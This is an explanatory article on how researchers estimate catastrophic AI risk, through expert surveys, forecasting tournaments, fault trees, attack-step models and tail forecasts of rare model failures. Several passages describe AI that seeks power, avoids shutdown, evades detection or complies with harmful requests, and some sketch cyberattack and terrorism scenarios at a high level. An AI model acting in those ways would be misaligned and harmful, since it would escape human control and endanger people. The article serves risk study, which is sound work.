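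A simple check would be to track the largest incident's share of all losses so far. As the record grows, that share shrinks towards zero if the average loss is finite, but single incidents keep making up a large part of the total if the average is infinite. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each generation of AI systems, because a long record of chatbot errors could hide a change in the losses that agents cause. The case for a heavy tail would weaken considerably if the largest losses levelled off while use kept growing, and faults at the main providers stayed contained. It would strengthen if single faults repeatedly spread to many companies and each new record loss was several times the last.

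## What experts and forecasters estimate

There is no AI catastrophe on record to extrapolate from, so researchers mostly estimate the probability of one by asking people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

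Some experts and forecasters estimate the chance of extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. Their estimates also cover different time periods. Respondents to a single survey answer the same question, but each of the main surveys uses a different one.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

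AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, from 1,489 answers. The small rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion shifted than the doubling of the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5% or less, the median is about 5%, and a few more people moving up to 10% would double it.

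Neither figure can be used directly in the expected-loss argument. A researcher who answers 10% might think extinction has a 1% chance and disempowerment a 9% chance, so multiplying 10% by 8 billion deaths would be a mistake.

AI Impacts also tried other wordings, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to DailyAI. AI Impacts calls the answers consistent, and they are fairly close, but that spread puts the median below 10% in one version and at 10% or above in another. Researchers gave the highest answers when asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. That is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves,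 but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

Some surveys ask for verbal ratings instead of probabilities, and a rating such as "somewhat plausible" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

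Survey results also depend on who replies. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. If 30% of AI researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they would make up 46% of the replies. Nobody has shown that worried researchers do reply more often, but the possible error is as large as the differences between question wordings.

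*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection, a survey that put an adapted version of the question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The organisers had also added a condition that AI development went "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, so selection wasn't the only difference.

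*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their agreement with the newest human median adds little evidence, because the models learned from human-written text that probably includes reports of earlier surveys.

### Mean or median

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 12.2%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, is 0.9%. If the most worried forecaster drops out, the mean falls to 2.8%.

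Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that Weitzman averaged the forecasts of a power law and a normal distribution. The drawback is that some people say 50% when they have no idea. If one respondent in ten does so, those answers contribute five percentage points to the mean. They barely affect the median, but the median would also stay the same if every worried respondent went from 20% to 90%. For AI Impacts' 2023 question, the median of 5% describes the typical researcher, while an expected-loss calculation that weights every researcher equally would use the mean of 16.2%.

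### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions about world events. Participants answered 172 questions, argued with one another and revised their forecasts. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

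The institute tried to find the causes of this gap in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved far. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

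The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These estimates are close partly because the question covers a broader list of harms, but the two groups also seem to disagree more about how soon AI could become dangerous than about whether it ever could.

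Of the 172 questions, 38 near-term ones had resolved by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results and shows that both groups badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
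| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect faster progress in the same kind of AI. Their combined strength is closer to that of a single result, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four, than to that of four independent results, which would favour them by about 65 to 1. The results also concern how fast AI improves, and someone can forecast that correctly but still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

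The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about clean energy. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction forecasts to trust. Individual participants also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

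Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. However, the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

Track records are also poor evidence of how well forecasters estimate very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.1% scores only slightly better than a forecast of 1% when the event doesn't happen, and a single disaster cancels the gain from about 250 such questions. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored at all. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked whether the tournament's incentives were bad.

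### The current forecasting panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys regularly alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the May and June 2026 round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe from AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That threshold is over 800 million deaths, far short of extinction. The experts gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

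| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining these estimates into a single number requires a probability for each world. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the figure for 2100 is 4%. With an even split, it is 6%. The tournament's record matters here because forecasters who underestimate progress will put too much weight on the top row. Even the smallest entry, 0.08%, implies at least 640,000 expected deaths, more than the 500,000 expected from the even chance of a million deaths used for comparison in the expected-loss argument.

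Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities than experts on AI questions. The public gave 35%.

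The question closest to gradual disempowerment was whether two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at roughly 25%. People might later restore democracy, so this is not an estimate of permanent disempowerment.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The estimates in the survey by Saeri and colleagues are far higher. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In total, 272 experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

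For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before (business as usual), and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the mean chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

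| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

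The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or higher under business as usual. Assuming pragmatic efforts, they put only five that high, but none below 5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify what those efforts would be, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

The intervals reflect only how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, and don't account for how wrong the experts might be. The figures are also means, and the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe. If their answers were as skewed as those to AI Impacts' 2023 question, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%.

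The answer format may also have raised the estimates for every risk. People who have to divide points among categories tend to give some to every category, and an expert who divided them evenly would put 20% on catastrophe without considering how likely it was. This can't explain why some risks scored much lower than others.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried, and that experts on a particular risk may be especially worried about it. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form.

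Experts' mean estimate of the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, was about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic efforts. Their written comments show a deeper disagreement that these averages don't capture. Some thought such a catastrophe was unlikely but would unfold rapidly if it came. Others thought current kinds of AI couldn't have goals of their own, and that any harm would come from the values people had built into them.

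### What counts as a catastrophe

The study treats $100 billion in losses as equal in severity to a million deaths. Its scale labels a loss of that size "economic collapse", though it is less than 0.1% of annual world output. PPC Land quotes one panelist who objected that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work at $50,000 each would exceed $1 million in damage, even if AI benefited everyone else. At the same salary, two million workers losing a year's pay would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

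The threshold was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial run, because some risks, including cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

Publicity for the study made the result easy to misread. The University of Queensland (2026) announced "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts gave one probability for the whole list, so how much of it was for deaths is unknown.

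### Do the 24 estimates fit together?

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 - 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they didn't ask for the overall chance and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would equal that of the largest risk, 21.5%.

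The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the risks are correlated. The five in the table contribute 0.9, thirteen more at 10% contribute 1.3, and the remaining six at 5% contribute 0.3. The experts' answers therefore imply that, on average, at least 2.5 of the 24 risks will turn catastrophic by late 2030. A typical catastrophe would have to fall under about 12 of the 24 risks at once if the overall chance of a catastrophe is 21.5%, or under five if it is 50%.

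It is quite possible for one catastrophe to count under five headings. A pandemic from a virus designed with AI would fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Experts might also count it under competition between developers, governance failures and AI that nobody can interpret, which are causes of a catastrophe more than separate catastrophes. It is harder to believe that one catastrophe would count under twelve. Either the experts collectively think a catastrophe within five years is quite likely, or they gave each risk more points than they would have if considering all 24 together.

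The forecasting panel's answers suggest the second. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster, if it happened by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplied by the 62% chance that it happens at all, that gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. A disaster that kills at least 50 people should be more likely than one that kills at least a million, yet the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a probability higher than 16%. The comparison is rough because the Delphi scale also counts political harms and losses that build up gradually, while the panel considered single events.

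Some of the gap between the Delphi study and the tournament comes from their different thresholds. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave a 0.35% chance, and its superforecasters 0.01%, that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of more than a million deaths is 21.5% and larger tolls follow a power law. The chance of more than 800 million deaths, about 10% of humanity, is then about 0.4% with a tail index of 0.6, similar to that of wars, and about 0.014% with an index of 1.1. People who agree on the chance of more than a million deaths could therefore differ as much as the tournament's two groups did if they disagree about how heavy the tail is. The true chance of more than a million deaths is probably lower than 21.5%, since that figure includes disasters that kill nobody.

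The Delphi study's five-year forecast period ends in late 2030. If no catastrophe happens by then, that will be strong evidence against the 85% reading but almost no evidence against the 21.5% reading, which implies a 78% chance of no catastrophe. A repeat survey could make this test much more decisive by asking the same experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 risks, with separate answers for catastrophes defined by deaths and by financial losses.

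## Estimating risk by building scenarios

Surveys ask experts for the chance of a whole catastrophe at once. Engineers who study rare accidents usually break the accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. This lets them use data on common faults to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). No manufacturer could test an aircraft for that long, about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers calculate the rate of such failures from the failure rates of the parts.

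### Fault trees and event trees

A committee under Norman Rasmussen prepared the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail, or if it loses both the electricity grid and its backup generator. When the reactor needs cooling, each pump has a 1% chance of failing, the grid 2% and the generator 5%. If these failures are independent, the reactor loses both pumps 1 time in 10,000 and both sources of power 1 time in 1,000. The chance that cooling fails for either reason is about 0.11%. The tree also shows which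 improvements would reduce the risk most. A third pump would lower the chance only to 0.10%, but a second generator would lower it to 0.015%.

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Cooling then fails 0.11% of the time, a figure that comes from the fault tree, and the building around the reactor leaks in 10% of those cases. Multiplying along this branch gives one release of radiation in about 9 million years.

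These figures are far too low if one event can cause several failures. If floods are common enough that the generator also fails in half of all grid outages, the reactor loses both sources of power 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its generators.

Critics attacked the assumptions and calculations of the Reactor Safety Study, but nuclear engineers kept its approach and refined it in later studies. The approach suits reactors because engineers know what each pump and valve does, can list the ways it can fail and have records of how often it fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with separate failure rates. An AI system may also find ways of reaching its goal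 that its developers never listed. The paper compares modelling an AI system to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

### Modelling an attack one step at a time

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI, avoid this difficulty by dividing up the attack instead of the AI model. They calculate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as:

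harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. The researchers estimate all these quantities for attackers without AI, then ask experts to estimate the "uplift", which is how much an AI model with given test scores would change those quantities. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

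The test scores alone would not be enough to estimate the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom and how.

Small improvements at each step can multiply into a large increase in risk. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and must pass three steps, with success chances of 20%, 10% and 5%. They succeed 0.02 times a year on average, or once in 50 years. If AI raises each chance by half, to 30%, 15% and 7.5%, they succeed 0.0675 times a year, or about once in 15 years. The hardest step leaves the most room for AI to help. Raising the 5% step to 50% would multiply the successes by ten, while even certain success at the 20% step would multiply them only by five.

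*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on one step of a cybercrime scenario. In the scenario, a gang sends tailored fraudulent emails to a large American company, installs malware, takes control of its systems and steals from it or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the gang succeeds in creating and installing the malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

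The experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI models' cybersecurity skills. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one its AI could reliably solve. The last column of the table shows how much the expected damage would grow if AI helped with nothing else.

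| AI available to the gang | Chance of success with malware | Expected damage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | The same |
| Models of the time, such as o1 and GPT-4o | 30% to 35% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| A model that can solve the hardest puzzles | 40% to 65% | 1.6 to 2.6 times |

If AI also raised the gang's chances at two other steps by 30% each, those increases would multiply the damage by another 1.7.

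The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle and disagreed widely. They also knew the 25% figure, which may have kept their estimates close to it. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the bottom row is probably more relevant now. But the experts assumed that the gang could use the model freely. If safeguards kept half the gangs from getting any help, a model that raised the chance to 65% would raise the average across gangs to only 45%.

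SaferAI's researchers have since modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, partly by using language models in place of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports the results and warns against basing decisions on the figures without further validation. Breaking a risk into steps still requires judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. But each judgement is narrower, so critics can identify the one they dispute and sometimes test it.

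### Why the range matters as much as the estimate

An estimate of 0.02 successes a year means little without its range of uncertainty. Suppose the experts' uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.02 and a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.002 and 0.2. The mean is then about 0.053, or one success in 19 years, compared with one in 50 at the median. About 40% of that mean comes from the 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.2.

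Greater uncertainty raises the mean even if the median stays the same. If the 90% range ran from 0.0002 to 2, the mean would be about one success a year, fifty times the median. But the high mean is easy to dispute because it depends on the upper end of a range that experts may have chosen with little evidence.

### Bayesian networks and rough bands

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can miss causes that several steps share. A Bayesian network includes these causes in a diagram in which arrows connect each factor to the factors it influences. A table gives each factor's probability for every combination of its direct causes.

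Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is good at hacking. If it is, attackers who use it have a 50% chance of breaking into a company and a 50% chance of then avoiding detection. If it isn't, each chance is 5%. The overall chance that attackers succeed at both steps is 7.7%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 18.5%, gives only 3.4%, which is too low because a model that is good at hacking makes both steps more likely to succeed.

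Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. Suppose a model that is good at hacking has a 90% chance of passing a test, and a poor one has a 10% chance. If the new model passes, the chance that it is good at hacking rises from 30% to 79%, and the chance that an attack passes both steps rises from 7.7% to 20%.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a limit. Its case study is phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware). AI can make these messages more convincing and personal and help attackers send more of them, but it can also help filter them out. A network can include these defences as well as the attacks.

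But the tables grow quickly. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and there is rarely enough data to estimate them. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers who change their methods after defenders respond.

Wisakanto and colleagues are more concerned with finding overlooked dangers than with precise numbers. Assessors using their method work through a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from the damage, and consider harms that could result from the system's competence or incompetence. They then place each danger in a broad band of likelihood and severity and record their assumptions.

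When the evidence is poor, probability bands represent the uncertainty better than a figure such as 3.7%, but the resulting estimate can span a very wide range. If each of three steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of passing all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That may be enough to distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one, but it seldom settles a close decision.

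### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also multiplied probabilities to produce one of the best-known estimates of existential risk from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns a probability to each of six premises about what would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
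|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
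| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses closely related claims and gives scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples of powerful tasks.

Carlsmith first published his estimate of about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Modest changes to the six probabilities can double the result. Raising the first five by ten percentage points each and the last to 100% gives about 13%, while lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that AI seeks power is 55% or 75%, so the argument is more useful for showing what someone has to believe than for producing a precise number.

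The estimate also covers only one of the many dangers from AI that Carlsmith acknowledges. It leaves out, for example, an engineered pandemic or a dictator who controls AI that works as intended.

### Does multiplying many steps understate risk?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. He gave Trump an even chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but there are good reasons to think such estimates are often too low.

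Each probability should assume that the earlier stages have already happened, which people tend to forget. A candidate who has survived four stages of selection is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, if AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that they were dangerous and that people were bad at stopping them.

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. They give the third, fourth and fifth premises probabilities of 60%, 85% and 60% if control is hard, and 20%, 45% and 20% if it is easy. The averages match Carlsmith's figures of 40%, 65% and 40%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 8%, not his 5.1%. Carlsmith asked for the chance of each premise given the earlier ones, so multiplying his figures together is a mistake only if he didn't estimate them that way.

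People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who believes each of six premises is 95% likely should conclude that there is a 74% chance that all six are true. If they cautiously write 80% for each, they get 26%. A chain of premises can also miss other routes to catastrophe that don't require every premise to be true.

The same habits can also make risk look too high. Someone might list six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive and cautiously give each an 80% chance, which implies a 74% chance of disaster. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, and writing down each step can correct that error.

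Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, though the critics are right about how people fill them in. A useful check is to estimate the probability of disaster from the steps that lead to it, then the probability of safety from the steps that lead to that. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least some of the estimates need to change.

### Imagining disasters and pricing them separately

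Any chain of steps starts with a scenario somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of such scenarios is the main weakness of current risk analysis. The paper takes its approach from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. No such attack has happened, but the details let insurers estimate the damage.

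For AI, one group would write scenarios of this kind, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would multiply each scenario's frequency by its average damage, add up the results, publish the total and repeat the process with a new scenario. One example in *Dark Speculation* is a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars.

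Suppose there are ten possible disasters, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and an average loss of $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who thinks of only three would estimate $150 million. The gap is largest for dangers with no precedent, because people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst that could happen.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent both panic and complacency. The writers can make a story as alarming as they like, because the underwriters have no stake in it and can call it nearly impossible. A detailed story also shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. In the subway example, the authorities might watch for suspicious requests to AI models or monitor laboratories that hold the necessary chemicals.

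Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. But their mathematical model assumes that errors in the underwriters' estimates of damage cancel out on average, and people may consistently overestimate very small probabilities. If a hundred scenarios each had a true chance of one in a million per year and the underwriters estimated each chance at one in a thousand, they would expect 0.1 disasters a year instead of 0.0001. Adding more scenarios would then increase the error in the total. The model also requires the average loss per disaster to be finite, so for the heaviest tails the underwriters would have to choose a ceiling on losses.

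Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats disasters as independent, but real ones may come in clusters. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to avoid detection might choose a plan nobody had written about. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce both dangers but make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### Missing scenarios, dependence and validation

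*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, is based on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling discussed many of these difficulties. Participants warned that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help a company decide which danger to reduce first, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. If a model overestimates the probabilities of its scenarios, the true risk may even be below the supposed lower bound.

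Dependence between steps is hard to account for because the number of possible connections grows quickly as a risk model adds uncertain quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current risk models treat all the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating every connection could add more uncertainty than it removes, so some participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data.

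The workshop favoured using several simple risk models with different assumptions. If their damage estimates differ but the same precaution ranks first in all of them, a government can act on the ranking. If the rankings differ too, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. Similar results would be less reassuring if all the risk models relied on the same experts, or on language models trained on the same text. Asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI is also somewhat circular.

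Validating the estimates is the hardest problem, because the disasters that matter most have not happened. In the earlier example, attackers succeeded an average of 0.02 times a year without AI and 0.0675 times with it. The chance of no successes in ten years would be 82% at the first rate and 51% at the second, so a decade without one would hardly show which rate was right. What attackers can do without AI will also become harder to measure as more of them use it.

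Researchers can still check individual steps. Over the same ten years, attackers would make 200 attempts, and about 40 would pass the first step without AI, compared with 60 with it. That difference would be easy to detect. But only about 4 would pass the second step without AI, compared with 9 with it, and most likely none would pass the third in either case. Researchers would therefore have the least data on the steps closest to disaster. They could collect more by having volunteers start partway through a simulated attack, some with an AI model and some without, but they would have to assume that real defenders respond as the simulated ones do.

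## Forecasting rare failures from tests of models

Many risk models require an estimate of how likely an AI model is to misbehave. Developers can test for misbehaviour before release, but they run thousands or perhaps millions of tests, and people then use the model billions of times. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that, for one prompt in 100 million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million tests would have a 99% chance of missing every such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about 100 of them.

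A model with a perfect test record can therefore still fail many times in use. If a model passes a million independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in a million, which still allows up to about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. To learn more from the same number of tests, researchers either extrapolate from inputs that nearly caused a failure, or make failures more common during the test and correct the estimate afterwards.

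### Near misses as data

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes a model produce a given behaviour. If that probability is 1%, the model passes 99 tests out of 100 on average, so a single test would probably make the query look harmless. Even a 1% probability is a warning that similar queries could elicit the behaviour.

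Many requests that look safe when tested once still have some chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with safety training. With randomness switched off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With randomness on and 10,000 answers per request, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. The rate for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

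Small elicitation probabilities also add up over many queries, so a bad answer can be likely even when no single query is dangerous.

### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = -log(-log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%.

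The testers then rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 exceeds. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, with slope a and intercept b:

log(1/n) = a × s + b

Solving for the score gives the level Q(n) that one query in n exceeds (the paper misprints the sign of b here):

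Q(n) = -(log n + b)/a

The testers forecast the worst query among 10,000 by setting n to 10,000 and converting the score back into a probability. Suppose the slope is -2 and the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1.1%, which makes b about -7.6. Every tenfold increase in n adds 1.15 to the score, which divides -log p by about 3.2.

| Query | -log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
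|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 4.51 | -1.51 | 1.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.43 | -0.36 | 24% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 64% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.14 | 1.95 | 87% |

A test of 1,000 queries covers the first two rows, and the other two are forecasts. The test might contain no query that produces the behaviour more than a quarter of the time, but the line predicts that a deployment of 10,000 queries will include one that produces it more than half the time.

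Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, may explain why the scores would follow a line. Under this theory, the highest values from many different distributions tend towards one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give a loose argument for expecting the Gumbel shape here, but their main evidence is that the line often fits.

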